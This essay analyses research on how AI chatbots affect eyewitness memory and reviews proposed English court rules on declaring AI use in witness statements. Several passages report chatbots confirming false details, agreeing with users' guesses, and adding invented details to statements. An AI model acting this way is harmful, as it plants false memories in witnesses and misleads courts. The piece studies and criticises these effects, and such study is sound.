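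The direction therefore requires people to avoid, as far as possible, any practice that might alter a witness's recollection. They may refresh her memory with a document only if she wrote or saw it while the facts were fresh in her mind, which rules out a chatbot's draft produced months later. She should say in her own words how well she remembers important disputed facts. Her lawyers must not ask leading questions about those facts, which are defined to include questions that put "information into the mind" of a witness.

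Litigants in person in business trials are not bound by the interview rules, but the general duty to protect recollection and the advice to keep drafts to a minimum still apply to them. A litigant who asks ChatGPT to improve a statement six times is ignoring that advice.

### The 2024 experiment

Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues ran the first of the main experiments on chatbots and witnesses, reported in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024). They showed 200 people a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security video of an armed robbery at a shop. The participants then played a short game of Pac-Man before being split at random into four groups of 50.

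One group took the memory test without any earlier questioning. A second filled in a survey of 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which were misleading. One of the five asked about a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", although they had arrived on foot. The third group got the same questions from a chatbot with a fixed script. The fourth got them from a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4, which also commented on each answer.

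The researchers had instructed GPT-4 to support the false details. If a participant agreed that there was a car, the chatbot confirmed it and might add that the camera had probably filmed the car. One participant correctly doubted that any robber had a tattoo. The chatbot replied that this did not match the records, and the participant later reported seeing a tattoo.

Everyone then answered questions about the video, and nearly all did so again a week later. The table gives the average share of the five false details that people in each group accepted.

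| Earlier questioning | Same session | One week later |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4 chatbot with feedback | 36.4% | 36.8% |

These figures are shares of details, not of people. Participants in the GPT-4 group accepted an average of 1.8 of the five details, compared with 0.5 in the group with no earlier questioning. The scripted chatbot's results did not differ significantly from the survey's, which suggests that the feedback did more damage than the chat format.

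The effect of GPT-4 lasted over the week, but the GPT-4 group's lead over the group given a badly worded survey fell from about 15 percentage points to about 8, because the survey group got worse. People who had not been questioned before the first test also got worse, perhaps because that test had mentioned things like the tattoo.

Chan and colleagues also report that confidence in false memories was about twice as high in the GPT-4 group as in the unquestioned group. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the averages must have counted answers that were not false memories as zero. Any false memory scored at least 1 on their scale, yet the unquestioned group averaged 0.475. The GPT-4 group's average of 1.02 may therefore be higher partly because its members had more false memories, whether or not they were surer of each one.

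### Later experiments

Several of the same researchers ran another study, *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), in which 180 people read an article. Some then read an honest or misleading summary of it, some discussed it with an honest or misleading chatbot, and the rest did neither. The misleading chatbot produced significantly more false recollection. The study tested only immediate recall of material with no personal relevance to the participants, according to PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*. The result supports the 2024 finding, but the study did not repeat the 2024 experiment with new witnesses.

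Errors in an AI-generated report can impair memory even if the reader never talks to a chatbot. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) gave 432 people an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident. A day later, the participants read either an accurate AI-generated police report or one containing errors. The errors significantly impaired memory and affected how people saw the incident. Actively looking for mistakes or watching body-worn camera footage largely reduced these effects, although Spearing and colleagues call the protection "partial" in a conference summary. A witness without footage could still check a chatbot's draft on the assumption that it contains mistakes.

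Chatbots can also improve recall. In *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, Dando and Adam (2025) showed 90 people a one-minute film of a shop robbery. Within ten minutes, a third answered brief questions from a chatbot called ChatCharlie, a third answered an interviewer in person, and the rest gave no early account. A week later, everyone had a full interview. The ChatCharlie group recalled an average of 57 correct details, the in-person group 52, and the group with no early account 38.

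The gain in correct details did not come with a significant rise in errors. Accuracy was 89 per cent in the ChatCharlie group and 85 per cent in the group with no early account. The paper's text reports fewer made-up details after an early account, but its table shows slightly higher averages. People's stated confidence did not predict their accuracy.

ChatCharlie differs greatly from the chatbot in the 2024 experiment. It asks questions based on police guidance and stores the answers without telling people they are right. It also questioned people within minutes, when they still remembered a good deal. The two results are therefore compatible, and they suggest that what a chatbot says and when it says it matter more than whether a witness uses one.

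*Tell Me What I Missed* (Zhou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment, the closest to real statement drafting. Twenty-eight people watched a 36-second video of an apparent robbery and, 15 minutes later, wrote a witness statement with GPT-4. Thirteen used the ordinary version, and the other 15 used one set up to follow a witness interview protocol. That version might ask what colour a vehicle was, but not whether it was red.

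An hour after they finished writing, both groups answered about 24 of 50 factual questions correctly. Nobody wrote a statement without GPT-4, so this doesn't show that the ordinary version is harmless. With so few people, the scores are also compatible with a true difference of about three questions in either direction.

People who had used ordinary GPT-4 judged the intruder more harshly, but this could easily be chance, because it was the only significant difference among the four sets of opinions the researchers compared. In the guided group, people who felt they understood the event clearly tended to score better on the facts. In the other group, people who felt this way tended instead to trust GPT-4's output more.

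Participants' comments show that they noticed when ordinary GPT-4, which had not been told to mislead anyone, described sounds in a silent video. They found it harder to judge plausible additions about clothing or the number of people present. One participant suspected that the draft contained added details but "didn't know how to correct it". Another asked for help remembering and got a question about whether an accomplice had acted as a lookout. A solicitor preparing a statement for a business trial should not ask a question like that about an important disputed fact.

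### How far the results apply in court

The 36 per cent figure from the 2024 experiment is not an estimate of how often ChatGPT corrupts a real witness's memory. The researchers set up their chatbot to promote chosen false details and to present itself as working for the police. An ordinary chatbot helping with a statement has no list of false details and no police records to cite.

But a chatbot can do harm without being told to deceive. Many chatbots tend to agree with their users, so a witness who guesses that the van was white may get a confident paragraph about a white van. Praise, like the reassurance in the R v FGD coaching material, could have a similar effect. Earlier research on witness interviews, which Chan and colleagues cite, found that confirming feedback increased false memories and people's confidence in them.

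Watching a video is also different from being there. A person who lived through an event may have more to remember, and a witness who could send someone to prison has more reason to be careful than a volunteer. But real witnesses may have been terrified or drunk. In one study described by Loftus and colleagues, military personnel went through a harsh 30-minute interrogation during training, and false information could mislead them afterwards, even about who had interrogated them. The evidence on alcohol is less consistent. People who were drunk when they saw a staged theft were more suggestible a week later, but a review of many studies found no significant increase in inaccurate details.

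The experiments probably understate the danger because their delays were short. Participants were given false information minutes or a day after the event, while a witness in a civil case may first describe a meeting to a chatbot two years after it took place. She may then reread her statement several times before trial, and the experiments did not test the effect of this rereading.

The research also lacks a comparison with human help. Gestmin described lawyers altering memories, and the police statements that Milne and colleagues studied contained details no witness had mentioned. A chatbot might be worse because it is always available and can redraft a statement any number of times. It might also be better than a hurried officer, particularly if it asks open questions and adds nothing. Zhou and Chan both used GPT-4, which is now an old model, and newer ones could have a larger or smaller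 effect on memory.

Warnings about false information may help. They generally work better before someone encounters it than afterwards, although the evidence is mixed and the protection can fade. A review of many experiments found that later warnings still cut the effect of false information by nearly half on average, and warnings about specific details work better than general ones. *Trained but still tricked* (2025) found that training people to check where their memories came from did not reduce false reports, though that study involved invented events from people's own lives.

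### What a study of real drafting would need

A useful experiment would stage an event for people to take part in, such as a business meeting or a minor dispute in a shop, and record it with hidden cameras to establish the facts. Several months later, some participants would write a statement alone, some with an ordinary chatbot, and some with a solicitor. Researchers would need the group writing alone to separate the chatbot's effect from ordinary forgetting, and the solicitor group to judge whether banning chatbots would improve anything.

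The researchers would also need to know what people remembered before they got help. Zhou and colleagues left out an early memory test because their pilot suggested that the test itself could change memories. A larger study could address this by testing only half of each group at the start.

Researchers could use the chat logs to trace each detail to whoever mentioned it first. They could also count additions, omissions and changes of strength, such as "quick" becoming "considerable speed". An error in the draft may not have entered the participant's memory, so participants would have to answer questions months later without the statement in front of them. For each detail, they should say how sure they are and whether they saw it, read it or worked it out. Having them bet on their answers, as in Wiechert's experiment, would help to separate sincere mistakes from answers given to match the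 signed statement. If many people could not tell which details came from the chatbot, that would be a problem for any rule that relies on witnesses to say whether AI influenced their evidence.

Finally, people acting as judges or jurors should watch the participants being cross-examined and decide whom to believe. The experiments on chatbots have so far measured only the witnesses, but a false memory does the most damage in court if it makes the witness more convincing.

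## The proposed declaration on AI in witness statements

The Civil Justice Council (CJC), the public body that advises on civil procedure in England and Wales, has proposed that witnesses of fact in civil cases declare that no AI tool "generated or influenced" the substantive content of their statements. The research on memory suggests that witnesses may not always know whether AI influenced their evidence.

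The Civil Justice Council agreed in January 2025 to set up a working group on how lawyers use AI to prepare court documents, according to its project web page, *Use of AI in preparing court documents*. Sir Colin Birss, a senior judge, chaired the group. It published its interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents*, on 17 February 2026 and its final report at the end of October.

The proposal builds on the existing requirement that a statement be in the witness's own words if practicable. The White Book, the commentary most civil judges and lawyers use, already says this requirement generally appears to rule out drafting with generative AI. The declaration would therefore mostly make witnesses confirm that they had followed an existing rule. Its main benefit may be to make them aware of that rule, which many of them have never heard of.

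### What changed between February and October

| | Interim report | Final report |
|---|---|---|
| Who declares | The lawyer who helped to prepare the statement | The witness of fact |
| What they declare | No use of AI to generate the content, including by rephrasing it | No AI tool generated or influenced the substantive content |
| Which statements | Trial statements prepared with a lawyer | Statements by witnesses of fact |
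| Experts | Explain any AI use beyond administrative tasks and name the tools | Declare AI use that generated or influenced the substance, with enough detail to test it |
| Asking the court's permission to use AI | A rule on applications might help | No requirement to apply |

The most important change is to who signs the declaration. A solicitor may have no idea that the witness ran her recollections through ChatGPT before their first meeting, and the witness doesn't know what software the solicitor's firm used. The October version, which the witness signs, catches her own use of AI much better, but it may leave her vouching for software she has never seen, unless her solicitor tells her about it. The obvious solution is for both to sign, as they already do for trials in the Business and Property Courts, where the lawyer certifies that the statement complies with Practice Direction 57AC.

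The wording also became broader. Under the February proposal, the lawyer would have declared that nobody had used AI to generate the content, including by "altering, embellishing, strengthening, diluting or rephrasing" the witness's evidence. Hill Dickinson's *CJC consultation on AI in litigation* (2026) took this to mean that AI should not generate, edit or rephrase any part of a statement. The word "influenced" probably came from the consultation. Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use* reports that the responses published in July raised concerns that AI tools might "reshape, embellish or otherwise influence evidence".

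According to Legal Futures, the working group was concerned with what AI did to a statement, whichever program the witness used. The declaration would therefore not stop anyone from using a particular program, as Carolino (2026) points out in *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings*.

In February the working group saw no need for a declaration on statements for pre-trial hearings if a named lawyer took responsibility for them. Neither Legal Futures nor Carolino mentions this exception when describing the final version. If the group has dropped it, that is an improvement, because a judge may grant an interim order based on a statement without anyone questioning the witness.

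The final report exempts statements that lawyers prepare and sign themselves, such as one explaining why a client needs more time, unless the lawyer is giving evidence as a witness of fact. In Al-Haroun, where a client's fictitious cases appeared in both his own statement and his solicitor's, the exemption would probably have covered the solicitor but not the client. This seems backwards, although the solicitor already had a professional duty to check the cases.

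### Applying the wording

If the bystander who saw the van hit the cyclist types her own statement and runs a spell-check, she can sign the declaration. The Civil Justice Council calls spell-checking an administrative use of AI, along with grammar correction, transcription, accessibility software and formatting, as long as the software doesn't generate substantive content.

She needs to be more careful if the same program offers to improve her sentences. Accepting a grammar suggestion that replaces "quick" with "at considerable speed" makes the van sound faster. For business trials, the working group thought that a lawyer who used AI to find a better way of expressing the witness's words would appear to go beyond what the rules allow.

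Transcription is also less safe than its place on the list suggests. If software drops "shouting at them" from the end of a mother's sentence, it has changed what she said, and a test based on results should treat that as influence. A witness who reads the transcript and restores the words can correctly sign the declaration, but one who misses the error will sign a false declaration in good faith.

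A witness who gives a chatbot a few facts, gets back a complete statement and corrects its mistakes can't sign the declaration, because AI generated the content, even if every sentence is now true. Throwing the draft away and starting again might not help, because she has already read it and may remember some of its details as her own.

Translation is harder, as the asylum appeal in *AA v SOSHD* (Lee, 2026) shows. The First-tier Tribunal decided the appeal on 5 October 2026. A witness known as YR had written a letter confirming that the appellant belonged to the Muslim Brotherhood. He told the judge that someone had helped him write it and that his daughter had translated it. The judge then noticed a sentence at the end of the letter offering to adapt it to "a formal affidavit format" or "more neutral wording". Asked about AI, YR said he had written the letter in Arabic, used ChatGPT to translate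 it, and asked his daughter to check that the meaning was the same.

The sensible reading of the declaration is that, in YR's case, the Arabic text is the statement and the English text is only a translation of it. YR could not sign the declaration if it were read literally, because ChatGPT had generated every English word. But the substance was his, if his account was true, and a rule that stopped people from translating their evidence would be absurd. The Home Office's representative seems to have taken a similar view, since he did not argue that the translation weakened the evidence.

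The existing civil rules support this reading, because they require a party to file a translation of any foreign-language statement, with the translator's certificate that it is accurate. A chatbot can't sign that certificate, but a person who translates for the witness, such as his daughter, might. The Civil Justice Council also suggested allowing machine translation if the party names the tool, so that the other side can check the result by using it themselves. But a chatbot may translate the same sentence differently the next day, so it is better for someone who reads Arabic to check the translation against the original. If the witness dictated his story to a chatbot that produced only English, there is no Arabic original to check, and he should not sign the statement.

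The October wording causes problems when a witness relies on a chatbot's summary of documents. Suppose a project manager giving evidence about a late delivery asks a chatbot to summarise 400 emails, reads the summary, and writes her statement alone. AI has not written or rephrased any of it, so under the February wording her lawyer could have signed the declaration without much hesitation. But she learned from the summary which emails mattered, and it may have presented her question about a March delivery date as agreement to one. The summary has probably influenced her evidence, and after a few weeks she may be unable to say how.

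For business trials, the best-practice guidance attached to Practice Direction 57AC calls for particular caution when showing a witness a document that she did not write or see while the facts were fresh. A chatbot's summary of emails is that kind of document, but the guidance doesn't forbid it or settle whether a witness who read one could sign the declaration. Witnesses don't have to declare that a paralegal's chronology jogged their memory, though it could mislead them in the same way. The safest course is to use the chatbot to find the important emails and then read the emails themselves, and a practice direction could easily say that this is allowed.

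### What experts would disclose

Experts would face a different rule, because they may properly use AI for the substance of their work if they disclose it. The Civil Justice Council cites a 2025 survey of 525 expert witnesses by the training company Bond Solon, in which 20 per cent said they had used AI in the role. It also mentions Kohls v Ellison, an American case in which an expert drafted his report with AI and accidentally gave the court false information.

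Under the February proposal, an expert would have had to name the AI tools used and explain every use except administrative ones. The October version applies when AI has generated or influenced the substantive content, and the expert must give enough detail for the other side and the court to test the evidence.

While the group was still working, the New Law Journal reported an example Birss had given of where the line might fall. An expert who used AI to search a collection for important documents would not have to declare it. But if the expert claimed that these were the only important documents in the collection, the search method would matter and the expert would have to disclose the use of AI. The distinction is useful because it depends on what the expert is asking the court to believe. It would also work quite well for the project manager and her emails.

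Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, who was the working group's deputy chair, advised experts in November to tell their solicitors about any planned use of AI. Her advice, which So describes as in line with the council's recommendation, goes a little further because the solicitor would hear about the AI before the expert used it.

### Objections and replies

Lawyers' main complaint is that "influenced" is vague. Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* reports their concern that the word could cover even routine preparation and research. The wording has become less precise since an expert quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Consultation opens over AI use in English litigation* warned, in response to the February proposals, that "precision is needed".

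One reply is that courts often apply vague terms such as "if practicable", and that the practice direction is supposed to include guidance on preparing witness statements. A page of worked examples would address most of the lawyers' worries, but it would not help the project manager. Even if she understood the word "influenced", she could reliably say only what she did, such as reading a summary, and not how the summary affected her memory. The declaration would work better if it asked witnesses only whether an AI tool supplied any facts or wording and whether they read anything it produced about the events. The judge could then decide how much the AI use mattered.

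AI is also becoming part of ordinary software, so a witness may not know that she has used it. The Civil Justice Council thought it might soon be hard to tell when and how someone had used AI, and gave this as a reason why lawyers should not have to declare AI use in statements of case, the documents that set out each side's claim or defence. Witnesses may find this no easier to tell than lawyers do.

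The change in October partly addresses the problem. A witness who has to think about the resulting text only needs to know whether the sentence about the red light came from her, not whether her email program contains a language model. Most people can tell when they have just written the statement, but some can't, such as the immigration adviser who thought he might have clicked on Google's AI by accident.

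The most important objection is that the declaration will catch honest witnesses and miss dishonest ones. A careful witness who asked ChatGPT to tidy two paragraphs will worry, admit it and face an hour of questions, while one who had it write the whole statement will sign the declaration anyway. The working group accepted in February that people without lawyers might ignore a declaration.

Liars have always signed the statement of truth too, and courts still find it useful because it makes the lie more serious and easier to prove. If the man's chat log turns up later, the other side can show that he signed a false declaration without proving anything about the van. A compulsory question also removes some of the advantage of keeping quiet. In Godwin, the two witnesses got into difficulty partly because they had volunteered that they used a "digital assistant".

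But this reply works only if an honest witness has something truthful to sign. As reported, the declaration is purely negative, so a witness who did get help from AI can't truthfully make it. She can explain what happened in the part of the statement that describes how she prepared it, but a nervous witness may just sign the form she is given. Dolan and Hill suggest changing the statement of truth so that witnesses confirm either that the words are their own or that they did use AI. They report that House of Lords committees have recently introduced the second kind of statement for written evidence. Offering both options would do no harm and would make it much easier for witnesses to be honest.

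The proposed declaration would also treat AI differently from solicitors, who can rephrase a witness's evidence extensively without anyone declaring it. The difference isn't arbitrary, because solicitors have professional duties and, in business trials, must follow interview rules. But a solicitor's draft may be just as far from what the witness would have said. The Civil Justice Council recognised in February that, without a duty to keep notes or audio of the witness's interview, statements prepared using AI could mislead. Such a duty would improve human drafting too, and a judge could learn more from the record than from any declaration.

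### Litigants in person and false evidence

The working group's terms of reference covered lawyers and, later, experts. Its interim report excluded AI use by litigants in person and the use of AI "with the deliberate intention of placing false evidence before the court". Excluding deliberate fabrication is easy to defend, because sanctions such as contempt already cover it and someone prepared to lie in a witness statement would also lie in a declaration.

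Leaving out litigants in person is much more serious. Of the best-documented cases in 2026 in which AI helped with a witness's account, only Godwin was in a court that the declaration would cover, and neither party had a lawyer. Gibson and FGD were criminal cases. The Cornwall expert gave evidence in a family court and YR in an immigration tribunal, and both have their own procedural rules. YR's letter also had no statement of truth to which a declaration could have been added.

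Even if the rule had applied to the Godwin witnesses, it might have made little difference. Both denied that ChatGPT had changed their wording, so they would presumably have signed the declaration. Judge Klein would still have had the same doubt, because he would not have seen the first drafts.

The Civil Justice Council was cautious about requiring a declaration from people without lawyers, because it did not want to discourage them from using AI that might help them get justice, and because no regulator can discipline them. It thought a declaration might at least alert the judge to possible errors, but reached no conclusion. By October it wanted the subject considered urgently by the council itself and by the Civil Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the civil rules.

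The final proposal's wording may cover litigants in person anyway, since one who gives evidence about what happened is a witness of fact. The rule committee will have to decide whether it intends this. If it does, and Vos was right that almost every litigant in person now uses AI, many people will receive a form they can't honestly sign. Some of them will have used a chatbot because English is their second language or they can't write a formal document. This is the strongest reason to let witnesses declare that they used AI and explain how.

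### Rules in other courts

New South Wales has had a stricter rule since early 2025. A practice note from its Chief Justice identifies when people should not use AI for affidavits and witness statements, and requires each one to state that AI was not used in generating its content. In exceptional cases, a party can ask permission to use AI for a document attached to the statement. The English proposal has no such ban or permission procedure, but its test is wider, because the New South Wales wording, as the Civil Justice Council summarises it, doesn't mention influence. The project manager could therefore probably sign the New South Wales declaration.

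Some American judges require open disclosure instead. An order by a magistrate judge in Pennsylvania, which the working group also quotes, requires anyone who files a document prepared with generative AI to name the tool, identify the passages it produced and certify the citations. It also applies to people without lawyers. This disclosure shows the judge which passages to check, but marking them might be nearly impossible in a witness statement that someone has redrafted five times with a chatbot.

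Some coroners, who investigate unexplained deaths in England and Wales, have written their own directions on AI. Dolan and Hill reproduce one example, which begins with confidentiality and uploading documents to AI systems. They say the directions regulate AI-generated submissions, meaning the arguments people make to the coroner, and complain that such submissions are often very long and repetitive. A bereaved relative's account of a hospital visit is evidence, so directions about submissions may not apply to it.

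The judiciary's October 2025 guidance for judges usefully applies to litigants in person, and notes that chatbots may be the only advice some of them get. Lawyers who use AI responsibly generally have no reason to mention it, although this depends on the context. The guidance takes effect only once a judge suspects something and can then ask about the chatbot and what checks the person made. A declaration would come before anyone had noticed a problem. The two would work well together, since a judge who reads "I used ChatGPT to organise my notes" would know what to ask next.

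Northern Ireland went further than guidance when its Lady Chief Justice issued a practice direction on AI on 23 November 2026. Keers, in *Where the burden falls, Northern Ireland's new AI Practice Direction*, welcomes the direction's safeguards but wants clearer rules and more practical support, particularly for litigants in person. The two Northern Irish tribunal cases about AI-assisted statements, Hegarty and Humphrey, both involved litigants in person.

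### Criminal cases

Criminal courts in England and Wales have no equivalent declaration, and the council won't give them one because its remit is civil justice. The declaration under section 9 of the Criminal Justice Act 1967 covers whether the statement is true, not who or what wrote it. For now, criminal courts rely mainly on the Court of Appeal's condemnation of the Copilot statement in Gibson, its advice in FGD to discourage witnesses from preparing with AI, and the police pause on using AI for court statements. The judges in FGD also called for proper rules, as So reported in July.

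Copying the civil declaration into criminal procedure would solve only part of the problem. It might have stopped the officer in Gibson, who would have had to ask the victim to sign a false declaration or sign one himself. It would have done nothing in FGD, because the complainant's main evidence was an apparently untouched police interview and the rehearsal came years later. A civil witness could also sign her declaration truthfully in May and then practise her answers with a chatbot in October, so someone needs to ask her about AI again when she gives evidence.

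### Where the proposal stands

No rule change appears to have followed the final report by early December 2026, so civil witnesses do not yet have to make the declaration. The report makes 15 recommendations, according to Local Government Lawyer. Most of the work now falls to the Civil Procedure Rule Committee, which has to draft the practice direction and decide what "influenced" covers. The Master of the Rolls, who heads civil justice, normally makes civil practice directions with a minister's approval. In October, Legal Futures described Birss as the incoming Master of the Rolls, and he will probably be sympathetic to the proposal.

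The working group didn't want lawyers to declare AI use in their written arguments, so it asked lawyers' regulators to explore joint guidance and to include responsible AI use in professional training. Weightmans' *Civil Justice Council signals pragmatic approach to AI in court documents* had already called the review's direction reassuring for insurers and lawyers who use AI.

Litigants in person may have to wait longest for guidance, because the council and the rule committee have yet to consider what it should say. Birss has suggested a strict page limit for outlining their case, according to Legal Futures. This would help judges who now receive 60 pages written by a chatbot, but it would do little to make witness evidence more accurate, because a false detail, such as an invented red light, can fit in one line.
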